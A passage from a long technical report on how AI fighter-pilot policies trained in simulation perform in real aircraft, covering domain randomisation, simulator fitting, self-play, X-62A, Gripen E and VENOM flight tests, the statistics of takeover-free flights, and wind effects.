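| 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 |

The policy trained without variation did as well as any in the simulator but failed on the real drone, even though Ferede and colleagues had fitted the simulator to data from that drone. Training with 10% variation closed most of the gap. They conclude that further variation makes the drone more robust but slower. In 1,000 simulated flights per policy, the crash rate fell from 0.3% with 10% variation to zero with 20% or 30%. Each setting had only three real flights, but their results were similar, and the drop from 46 gates to 5 is far too large to be chance.

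The protection also applies only within the range used in training. Even with 30% variation, the policies for this drone crashed in nearly every simulated flight of a larger one. A policy trained on a range wide enough for both could fly both, but it passed only 31 gates with the small drone. The same trade-off would apply to a fighter. Training on a range wide enough to include serious damage would probably reduce performance when the aircraft is undamaged, as it is on most flights.

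Van Hamersveld and colleagues had a similar problem. They took their 30% range from other work and are not sure they needed that much. They also trained with as much camera noise as possible, because they had no measurements of the real detector's errors. They describe the result as "a very conservative policy". In combat, a pilot who keeps a large margin against every possible error may never get into a position to shoot.

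### Policies with memory

A more selective approach is to let the policy infer which aircraft it is flying. A single observation contains the aircraft's speed and bank angle but not its weight or the strength of its engine. A series of observations and commands gives evidence of both, because it shows how the aircraft responded to each command. To provide this history, designers can feed the policy several past observations at once or use a recurrent network, which keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them at each step.

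Van Hamersveld and colleagues gave their policy three snapshots spread over one second, which tripled its input from 38 numbers to 114. Bae and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Pierron and Lahire describe, used a recurrent network to interpret a simulated radar whose errors grew with distance. Each type of AI pilot took 18 to 21 days to train. Lockheed's policies for the AlphaDogfight Trials took up to a month even though they had perfect information, so the recurrent network may not have been what made training slow.

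Memory does not always help. Ferede and colleagues added up to three past states or past commands to their drone's observations and found no clear improvement. Giving one policy the drone's true physical properties, which is more than any memory could have inferred, made no clear difference either. These results surprised them, and they suggest that longer training might change them. Another explanation is that a drone flying through gates can correct itself well enough from its current observations, whereas a pilot who has lost sight of an opponent must rely on past ones.

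Extra inputs can also cause failures. An early version of van Hamersveld's policy received the time since the start of the chase, which was always small in the simulator. In the real aircraft, the program ran continuously while an operator switched its control on and off, so the number soon grew larger than anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input, which had not been useful.

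### Fitting the simulator to flight data

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. They fly the aircraft, move each control in turn, and record the commands and the resulting motion. Then they look for the values of lift, drag and so on that make the simulator's equations best match the recordings. Finally, they check the fitted model against a flight they didn't use to fit it.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues made three such flights. On the first, they used the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On the other two, they measured it with a small vane. In the data from the first flight, lift appeared to grow with this angle less than half as fast as in the data from the other two. A poor sensor on the test aircraft would have put an error into the simulator, and every policy trained there would have learned from it. Some properties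 remained uncertain even with the vane. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit for lift reached 0.80, but the fit for sideways force never exceeded 0.13.

Recordings also cover only the conditions in which somebody has flown. The largest angle of attack in these flights was around 25 degrees, and the team had no model of stalls, so they penalised the policy for flying at high angles of attack. This is sensible for a small drone, but a fighter in a close dogfight often needs to fly near its limits, where flight data is hardest and most dangerous to collect.

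The same method can correct a simulator after a policy has flown. Engineers replay the real flight in simulation from the same starting point, find where the two paths separate, adjust the model and train again. Ferede and colleagues did the replay and found that their 10% policy passed 46 gates in simulation and 38 or 39 in reality. Retraining takes the most computing. It took several hours for van Hamersveld's drone and could take weeks for a policy like Lockheed's.

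Even when a simulator fits flight data well, its parameters still need to be varied during training. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* also used a simulator fitted to flight data, but without this variation, known as domain randomisation, and its policies remained sensitive to errors in mass, inertia and motor limits.

A successful flight is weak evidence that the simulator is right. After their last flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. The policy had intercepted real targets anyway. They reasonably take this as a sign that the policy was robust, but a large error in the simulated physics had also gone unnoticed through a whole series of flights.

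### Models that state their own uncertainty

Fitting usually produces one best value for each property, with no measure of how reliable that value is. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme aims to take AI pilots from dogfights to beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. DARPA wants the programme to produce models that are fast and accurate, estimate their own uncertainty and improve automatically as more data comes in.

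Suppose a model predicts the distance at which a radar will detect a fighter. An ordinary model might give 60 kilometres. One that estimates its uncertainty might give 55 to 65 kilometres for a target approaching head on, where there is plenty of data, and 30 to 80 for one crossing at low level, where there is little. Training could then vary the radar widely in the second case and only slightly in the first, instead of applying the same 30% variation to everything. Engineers could also use the width of the range to choose the next test flight, and the new data would narrow the range.

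This would address the main weakness of domain randomisation, which is that somebody has to guess the ranges. However, it only works if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and a model can give a low uncertainty and still be wrong about conditions that its data doesn't cover. The Kalman filter on van Hamersveld's drone is a very simple example of a model that estimates its own uncertainty. During one real chase, its distance estimate jumped from 12 metres to 54, probably because the detector had locked on to something else, and the uncertainty was high, as it should have been. On another flight, the uncertainty estimate was no help because the filter was smoothly tracking the wrong object.

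### Opponents who fly strangely

Engineers can't measure how an enemy will behave the way they can measure an aircraft's drag. Self-play supplies opponents but doesn't solve this problem, because both sides learn from each other and may drift into a style of fighting that nobody else uses.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a program that got worse against an outside opponent as it continued training in a simple competitive game. After 8,000 rounds of training, it beat an opponent that moved at random 73.5% of the time, but after 12,000 rounds it won only 21.6%. The usual measure of progress, its results against its training partner, did not show the decline. Those results stayed close to 50% throughout because both programs were changing together. The paper recommends regular tests against a fixed opponent from outside the training.

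The standard remedy is for a program to practice against a pool of its earlier versions, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a program wastes time if it faces all its past versions equally often, because some are too weak or too strong to teach it anything.

An opponent pool still contains only behaviours that self-play has produced. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, AI pilots trained in three-against-three fights and then met opponents that chose to attack 70% of the time instead of 40%. They won 90% of these fights, and 83% when the teams grew to ten a side. The conditions did change, but the opponents were choosing among the same three learned behaviours as before, and the teams were always equal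 in number.

The Go program KataGo lost to a new attack after its developers had trained it against the first, which suggests that defences tend to lag behind attacks. An air force would have fewer chances to fix its AI pilots this way, because it might learn of a weakness only by losing aircraft.

### What nobody thought to include

Simulation's great advantage over flight is that it allows more trials. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) ran 5,000 simulated interceptions for every combination of altered aerodynamics and sensor distortion. With that many trials, a success rate near 50% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Van Hamersveld's drone flew against a real target six times, and the team counts three flights as interceptions, with the pilots taking over at the end to avoid a collision. Three out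 of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

But the 5,000 trials give precise results only for the simulated world. On the first of its six real flights, the drone chased a bird or a passing aircraft instead of its target. The human operators had made the same mistake when they confirmed the target on the camera feed. The policy flew normally, and the filter's estimates looked just like those of a successful chase. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had tried to simulate every kind of error the real camera would make, and had included jitter, bias, lost detections and delay, but their simulated camera never detected anything other than the target.

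False detections would probably be easy to add now, since one person took less than a week to build the missile zones, the sensor and the outdated map in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The difficulty is knowing what to add, and it took a real flight to show that false detections belonged in the simulation.

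## Flight tests of AI pilots in full-size fighters

A flight test puts an AI pilot in a real aircraft, but much of the fight can still be simulated. For example, the opponent can exist only in a computer. Test teams usually replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, so that they can tell which change caused a problem.

| Test | Opponent | How the AI pilot located the opponent | Published outcome |
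|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | From the simulation | "Some differences" from simulation, without figures |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | The F-16 sent its own position by data link | No takeover by a safety pilot in the dogfights; winners withheld |
| Gripen E, June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Onboard sensors, with help from a radar aircraft in some runs | No scores |
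| X-62A, April 2026 (HAVE HEAT) | Crewed T-38 trainer | An infrared sensor on the X-62A | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| Fleet F-16, July 2026 (VENOM) | None reported for the first flight | Not applicable | The AI pilot flew between a human's take-off and landing |

### The X-62A and its safety system

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and an upgrade in 2022 gave it enough computing power to run neural networks. A human safety pilot is on board for every AI test and can switch the AI pilot off and take over.

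The aircraft's computers also monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft comes close to one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. This system dates from the late 1990s, and the Air Force did not change it when it installed the AI pilots. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that the situation still looks bad for a moment after a trip, then slowly improves. He also said that every AI test had counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

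Gray was describing the AI pilot, the safety trips and the human together. An uncrewed fighter could keep the automatic limits but would have nobody on board to fly it after a trip.

### December 2022: real aircraft, simulated enemies

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI pilots flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used the aircraft for dogfights, and AFRL's own programme used it for one-on-one fights beyond visual range. Both programmes simulated the opponents and weapons, but the AI pilots were flying a real aircraft and had to stay within real airspace boundaries while they fought.

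DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had built the AlphaDogfight arena. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that their tests lasted 17 hours. This is presumably flying time, since DARPA describes flights over several days, and it averages about four hours per developer. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that skipping the planned tests on small aircraft saved a year or more.

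Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. Neither DARPA nor the laboratory published what the differences were or how large. An official from the laboratory's programme said the team could fly an AI pilot, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The data was also used to improve models of the aircraft, much as van Hamersveld's team used flight data to correct their drone simulator.

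The X-62A may also have made the gap look smaller than another aircraft would. In these tests it imitated an ordinary F-16, so its own software shaped how it responded to commands. In the BVR Sim experiments, a controller fitted to each aircraft greatly affected how well a policy coped with an unfamiliar fighter. A similar layer in the X-62A could have compensated for errors that would have shown up if the AI pilot had moved the control surfaces directly.

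### A drone dogfight in China

Before these flights, researchers in China had already tested an AI pilot against a human in real aircraft, although on a much smaller scale. South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small uncrewed aeroplanes, one flown by an AI pilot running on an onboard computer and the other by a human using remote control from the ground. The story is apparently based on Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning*. The journal received the paper on 8 October 2022, so the fight took place before then.

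The human made the first move, and the AI pilot countered it and settled in behind. The human then dived, hoping the AI pilot would follow and hit the ground, but it moved to where it could catch the human's aircraft pulling up. The human also slowed suddenly and changed course to make the AI pilot overshoot, but that did not work either. After about 90 seconds, the team stopped the fight because the human could not get away.

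The AI pilot faced a real opponent making unscripted moves, which the X-62A did not have in December. But the human watched the fight from the ground through a remote link, without the view or sense of motion a pilot has in a cockpit. According to the newspaper, the AI pilot made 1,000 decisions a second using data from onboard sensors or from the ground. If a ground station supplied the opponent's position, the AI pilot did not have to find its opponent.

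It is also a single fight, and a pilot who wins only one fight in 20 could still win it. The researchers concluded that the test had proved the engineering feasibility of AI piloting, which one fight is enough to show. They added that limited computing power on board can severely weaken an AI pilot, and that the real environment is more complex than the mathematical models in a ground simulator.

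### September 2023: a crewed F-16

The X-62A first flew against a crewed opponent, an F-16, in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights within a year, from the first installation of the AI pilots to the dogfights. The dogfights took place over a couple of weeks. The AI pilot first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose against the F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, closing at 1,200 miles per hour.

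At that speed, covering 2,000 feet takes just over a second. A safety pilot would have very little time to notice that the AI pilot had turned the wrong way, decide to intervene and move the aircraft, so the safety of such a pass depends mostly on limits the team set beforehand. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, sat in the X-62A while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

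The opponent was now real, but the AI pilot did not have to look for it. Hefron told reporters, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, that both aircraft carried pods that exchanged state information by data link, so the X-62A continuously received the F-16's position. No enemy would share its position, and the X-62A had no sensors of its own that could follow an opponent in every direction. The outlet points out that this is hard for any fighter. A radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and cameras give a direction but no distance.

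Hefron disputed the idea that the AI pilot had received perfect data. "There is still noise in that data", he said, and it was not as clean as in a simulation. Even a small delay can matter in a gunfight. Suppose, for illustration, that each position arrives a tenth of a second late. An aircraft crossing the X-62A's path at 400 miles per hour moves about 59 feet in that time. The gun cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials was 2 degrees wide and reached only 35 feet to either side of its centre at 2,000 feet, so an AI pilot that aimed at the reported position would miss. Software can correct for a known delay by projecting the opponent's path forward, but the projection is least reliable when the opponent is turning hard.

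Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that even with "perfect state data" the team found many deviations from the simulation. This is the clearest official statement that the gap exists in a full-size fighter. If the information about the opponent was nearly perfect, many of the deviations probably came from how the aircraft responded or how the human opponent flew. Valpiani did not list the deviations, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

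The Air Force also withheld the results. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to give the win/loss ratio for reasons of national security, and that Hefron said asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is a fair answer for a programme about safety and trust, but the most useful number the programme could publish for measuring the simulation-to-reality gap would be the AI pilot's win rate in the air, alongside the same pilot's win rate in the simulator.

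Hefron compared the result's limits to those of a self-driving car that does well on a closed test track but then fails in downtown San Francisco. Valpiani noted that there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as safe to fly.

### What one developer learned

Shield AI, one of the companies whose AI pilots flew the X-62A, gives more detail in *Autonomy for the World*. The company wrote this account partly to promote its products, but it is still useful because it describes a fault and its repair.

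Shield AI's programs trained against a league of opponents, as Heron's had, and fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before an AI pilot could fly, it had to pass tests in a detailed simulator and on real aircraft hardware on the ground. Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of the fights it started on the attack and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the AI pilot used the controls, how it managed g-forces and how accurately it aimed the gun.

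These figures were entry requirements, not flight results. They also depend on the opponent, since a score of 90% against a weak program is easier to reach than 60% against a strong one. Shield AI does not give the scores its AI pilots achieved in flight.

In the air, the pilots would call off a fight if either aircraft went below 10,000 feet or if the two came within 1,000 feet of each other. Both limits make the fight safer but less like the one in the AlphaDogfight simulator, where Falco could descend to 1,000 feet and shoot from 500 feet away. With a floor at 10,000 feet, an AI pilot can misjudge a dive by thousands of feet without hitting the ground. The floor is right for a test, but it means the AI pilot isn't tested at the most dangerous altitudes.

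The pilots found that the AI pilot was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that reduces the attacker's closing speed as it nears the target. Engineers added the rule to the AI's training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety in later tests.

In the simulator, the AI pilot had too little reason to avoid a fast approach. A human in the cockpit recognised the problem from experience, much as Banger's training rules in the AlphaDogfight Trials reflected dangers that the simulator left out. The fault was partly in the reward, because pilots did not want the kind of attack that counted as good in simulation. More accurate aerodynamics alone might not have revealed it. Engineers updated the AI pilots between flights, so they could fix problems like this quickly, but successive flights often tested different programs.

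### Limits that blend in

A safety trip stops the AI pilot altogether, which is a problem if the aircraft has to fight close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with a safe one and increases the share of the safe command as the aircraft nears a limit.

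To do this, the program keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre at that moment. In these tests the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. Let *h* be the smallest margin to any limit during the predicted turn. The share of the safe command is then

*s* = exp(−*b* × *h*)

where exp is the exponential function and *b* sets how early the system steps in. The aircraft receives

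(1 − *s*) × the pilot's command + *s* × the escape command

If *b* is 0.01 per foot, an invented value, the escape command makes up less than 1% of the blend at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and 100% at zero. The pilot feels growing resistance to the dangerous command and regains full control by steering away from the limit.

In one test, Singletary and colleagues set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and a human pilot tried to fly through both. The system kept the aircraft between them. It also kept the aircraft from crossing a boundary on the map and limited the g-forces on the pilot. The system passed all 14 test points in five flights.

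The method comes with a mathematical proof that an aircraft that starts inside the safe region will stay there. The proof applies to a model with no wind, in which the aircraft is a single point and its nose always points exactly in its direction of travel. The real controls respond with a delay, so in flight the g-force overshot the commanded value by fractions of a g, which cannot happen in the model. An error that small is harmless, but it shows that a safety system designed on a model also has a simulation-to-reality gap.

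A human flew all of these tests. If designers added the system to an AI pilot that had trained without it, the aircraft would respond differently to commands near a limit than it had in training, so they would also need to add the system to the training simulator. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Test Pilot School's HAVE HOLIDAYS programme tested enhanced safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the X-62A in April 2026 and also installed an outside company's AI pilot.

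### The Gripen E: a real opponent at long range

In 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI pilot called Centaur in beyond-visual-range combat. Saab (2025) reports three flights in a Gripen E between 28 May and 3 June. On the third, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* describes the first two as conducted via a simulator, but Saab counts them as flights in the aircraft. The most likely explanation is that the Gripen E was in the air and its opponents were simulated.

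Centaur flew the aircraft and signaled the pilot when to fire. The pilot stayed responsible for the shot, and the missiles were simulated. According to Helsing (2025), a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

The Gripen E used its own sensors to track the target, so Centaur depended less on a cooperative opponent than the X-62A's AI pilots had in 2023. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and directs other aircraft, also gave both fighters information about targets. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs switched off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. This field needs tests that cut off a source of information in flight, but Saab has not published how Centaur's performance changed.

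Trimble and DARPA describe AI pilots on an experimental aircraft, whereas Saab used a standard Gripen E. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the aircraft's design keeps software updates completely separate from the flight control system. Saab can therefore add an AI pilot without changing the software that keeps the aircraft stable, and can fly it outside military test ranges. Integrating the AI pilot took about eight weeks.

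Felstead also lists the mission plan and the rules of engagement among Centaur's inputs, so new orders could at least reach the policy. The published accounts of the flights do not mention any change of rules or mission in the air, or show whether Centaur would respond correctly to one.

Helsing estimates that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation, and describes its control of the aircraft as human-level. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with Centaur and said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support. Wandt saw the tests more closely than almost anyone else, but he was speaking for a company that wants to sell the aircraft. Neither Saab nor Helsing has released the outcomes of the fights.

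### HAVE HEAT: finding the target with an infrared sensor

After using the X-62A to test missile evasion in a project called HAVE REMY, Lockheed Martin tested it with an infrared sensor in April 2026. In these tests, called HAVE HEAT, the aircraft carried a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft and is already used on Air Force fighters. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the pod tracked a T-38 jet trainer and sent the data to an AI pilot, which then steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. The AI pilot did this 27 times in eight flights.

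A data link supplies the opponent's position whichever way the aircraft is pointing, but a pod can lose its target when the aircraft turns away, banks so that its own body blocks the view, or flies into cloud. The AI pilot's manoeuvres therefore affect what it can observe next, and a turn that improves its position may make the target harder to track. HAVE HEAT introduced this dependence into a real flight. It also removed the need for the target to report its own position, probably the largest single step towards realism since the first crewed opponent.

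An infrared sensor emits no signal for the target to detect, and radio jamming does not affect it. But a single sensor measures direction much better than distance, so the AI pilot must get the distance from another source or infer it from how the direction changes over time. Van Hamersveld's drone had the same difficulty with its camera.

An intercept is also easier than a dogfight. The aircraft has to reach a useful position relative to the target, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force describes the T-38 as fighting back. In a dogfight, two aircraft circle each other at close range, and the opponent would often be outside the view of a forward-looking sensor. The Air Force plans to add a radar and modern data links to the X-62A, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. Combining radar and infrared data should give better tracks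 if the software can match each radar contact to the right heat source.

The AI pilot also didn't have to decide whether the T-38 was an enemy, because the team had already chosen it as the target. Twenty-seven intercepts of the T-38 are good evidence that the connection from sensor to controls works, but much weaker evidence about what the AI pilot would do with several heat sources in view, including an airliner.

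### VENOM: an aircraft from the ordinary fleet

The X-62A is the only one of its kind, and results from it may not carry over to other fighters. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore converted a few ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that test pilots first flew the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that everything still worked. In July an AI pilot took control of one in flight.

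According to DARPA, the conversion kit connects the AI pilot to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a human can switch between manual and AI control. On the first AI flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI pilot and later took it back to land.

Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the earlier AI pilots on the X-62A had "perfect" information and had worked with simulations instead of live sensors. On the VENOM aircraft, they have to work with the same sensors, communications and flight characteristics as the rest of the fleet. Hefron had been less positive about the X-62A's information in 2024, when he stressed the noise in the data link. Both descriptions make sense, since the linked data were noisy compared with a simulator's but extremely good compared with a radar's. Valpiani's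 summary omits HAVE HEAT, which had used a live sensor on the X-62A three months earlier but which Lockheed Martin and the Air Force had not yet announced.

The first VENOM flight shows that an AI pilot can control a standard fighter. The harder tests come later, under DARPA's AIR programme. Valpiani described a sequence similar to a human pilot's training:

- dogfights, then one-on-one fights at growing distances
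- two against two, where an AI pilot also has to avoid its wingman and agree with it on targets
- four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master

The team will eventually add electronic warfare and simulated missiles. If DARPA keeps to this order and publishes the results, they will show how much performance an AI pilot loses each time another part of the fight becomes real. Valpiani said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs in the confusion of war.

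### What 21 flights can establish

The most often repeated result of the 2023 campaign is that no safety pilot had to take over during the dogfights. Its strength as evidence of reliability depends on how many flights there were.

Suppose that the chance of a takeover is *p* on every flight and that the flights are independent. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a takeover is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

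Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. For 21 flights, the highest value that survives is

1 − 0.05^(1/21)

or about 13%. A clean record over 21 flights is therefore compatible with a takeover on roughly every eighth flight. The true rate may be far lower, but these flights alone cannot demonstrate it.

Even the 13% figure assumes that all 21 flights were dogfights, which they were not. Kohler's count starts with the first installation of the AI pilots, so it includes the work that led up to the dogfights. It probably also includes at least some of the December 2022 flights against simulated opponents. If it includes all 12 of them, at most nine flights involved a crewed F-16. The Air Force's announcement does not give the actual number, so the table shows what a clean record would mean for several possible numbers of flights.

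| Dogfight flights without a takeover | Highest takeover rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 3 | 63% |

One flight can contain several dogfights, which would add some evidence. But they would share the same weather and aircraft, and often the same software version, so five fights on one flight provide less evidence than five on separate days.

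The AI pilot also changed over the course of the 21 flights. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. If the changes were improvements, the final version may have been safer than the calculation suggests. But each change could also have introduced a new fault, so earlier flights without problems are only weak evidence that the later software was safe.

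Kohler's statement covers only the switch that the safety pilots operate by hand, not the automatic safety trips. The Air Force has not said how often those trips disconnected an AI pilot. If they did so many times, the flights could still have been safe for the people on board without any manual takeovers, but it would suggest that the AI pilot often strayed towards the limits. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, which is evidence against the worst case.

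To show with the same confidence that takeovers happen on fewer than 1% of flights, a team would need 299 flights in a row without one. At the pace of December 2022, 12 flights in 16 days, that would take about 13 months. The team could not change the software during that time, though developers who are still improving an AI pilot have good reason to change it.

Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the pod and the AI pilot for HAVE HEAT, reports 27 successful intercepts but not how many the AI pilot attempted. If it attempted only those 27, and the attempts were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. If success depended mainly on conditions that stayed the same throughout a flight, such as haze or the state of the pod, the flights amount to only eight separate trials, and the rate could be as high as about 31%. If the AI pilot made 40 attempts, it failed on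 almost a third of them.

The small number of flights would matter less if the test teams published how the same AI pilot had done in simulation. Ferede and colleagues could expose a failure with three real flights per policy because they could compare each one with the same flight in simulation. The Air Force can make the same comparison for the X-62A, since it records each flight and feeds the data back into its models. It has said that real and simulated flights differ, but not by how much.

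## Weather: sensor measurements and flight experiments in wind

Weather may explain some of the differences that test teams found between simulated and real flights. It can change how the aircraft responds to the controls, what the sensors measure, or both.

| Weather | How the aircraft responds | What the sensors report |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts and turbulence | The same command produces a different roll, climb or turn from one moment to the next. | Motion sensors still work and register the disturbance. |
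| Icing | The wings give less lift and more drag, and stall at a smaller angle of attack. | Ice can block the probes that measure airspeed. |
| Wet runway | The tyres grip less, so braking and steering are weaker. | Little changes. |
| Cloud and haze | Little changes, apart from any turbulence or ice inside the cloud. | Infrared sensors and cameras receive a weaker signal from the target, or none. |
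| Rain | Little changes. | Radar loses power and picks up echoes from the drops. |
| Sun glare and background clutter | Nothing changes. | The detection program misses the target or reports one that isn't there. |

Weather may be the easiest of the complications to deal with because engineers can simulate it, though the evidence for this is much stronger for gusts than for cloud.

### How hard a gust pushes a fighter

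Most tests of learned controllers in wind use small drones, which are far more sensitive to wind than fighters are. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) estimates that a wind of 8 metres per second accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 metres per second squared, but a 0.83-kilogram racing drone at only 0.5.

Those drones hover on rotors. On an aircraft with wings, a gust acts mainly by changing the lift. If the aircraft flies at speed *V* and meets a rising gust of speed *w*, the air strikes the wing at an angle that is larger by about *w*/*V* radians. The extra upward acceleration is roughly

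½ × *D* × *V* × *w* × *c* × *S* / *m*

where *D* is the density of the air, *S* the wing area, *m* the mass and *c* the growth in lift per radian. The interceptor drone that van Hamersveld and colleagues built weighs 2.87 kilograms and has 0.46 square metres of wing and a *c* of about 3. At 25 metres per second, a gust of 2 metres per second accelerates it by about 14 metres per second squared, or one and a half times gravity. For a 12-tonne fighter with 28 square metres of wing, the same *c* and a speed of 200 metres per second, the result is 1.7. The fighter figures are round numbers close to those of an F-16.

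The fighter also crosses the gust sooner. Aircraft designers often describe a single gust by the formula

*w*(*s*) = (*p* / 2) × (1 − cos(2π*s* / *L*))

where *s* is the distance flown into the gust, *L* its length and *p* its peak speed. The gust builds up smoothly to its peak halfway through and dies away again. If it is 50 metres long, the drone spends two seconds in it and the fighter a quarter of a second. An AI pilot that acts 50 times a second would have about 12 chances to respond, so the conventional flight control computer has to do much of the work.

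A gust that poses no danger to an aircraft can still spoil its aim. For an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, the gust in this example changes the direction of the oncoming air by 0.6 degrees. The gun cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached only 1 degree to either side of its centre. If the nose swings by even part of that 0.6 degrees, an AI pilot that learned to shoot in still air may miss. Small drones are therefore a demanding test of staying on course in wind, but they provide little evidence about aiming a gun in turbulence.

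### Learned controllers in real wind

The best-known experiment is Neural-Fly, from the California Institute of Technology. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, flew a 2.6-kilogram drone with four rotors in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. They recorded two minutes of flight in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 metres per second. From these 12 minutes, a neural network learned a small set of force patterns that occur in every wind. During later flights, the program estimated the force of the air as a weighted sum of the patterns,

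force = *a*₁ × pattern 1 + *a*₂ × pattern 2 + …

and kept adjusting the weights to fit what the drone was doing. Changing a few weights is fast enough to do in flight, whereas retraining the whole network is not.

The drone then flew six laps of a 2.5-metre-wide figure of eight in winds up to twice as strong as any in the training data. The table gives its average distance from the intended path in centimetres. It also includes results for a conventional controller and one with acceleration feedback, which measures the drone's acceleration and corrects any difference from the acceleration it commanded.

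| Wind (metres per second) | Conventional | Acceleration feedback | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including those it had not trained in. But in the strongest wind, acceleration feedback without learning achieved most of the improvement. A version of Neural-Fly whose network had learned from a different drone, weighing 1.4 kilograms, also did well, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in that wind.

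Indoors, cameras around the room measured the drone's position to about a centimetre. Outdoors, the drone relied on satellite navigation. In wind of up to 4.9 metres per second, its average tracking error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the indoor error in similar wind. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the larger error to the poorer position data, though natural wind is also less regular than wind from fans.

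Neural-Fly follows a path chosen for it, so it does only part of an AI pilot's job. The same is true of the controller in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021), which holds the bank and pitch angles it is given. This controller is closer to an AI fighter pilot than Neural-Fly is, because it learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and flew a fixed-wing aircraft, the 3.8-kilogram Skywalker X8 drone.

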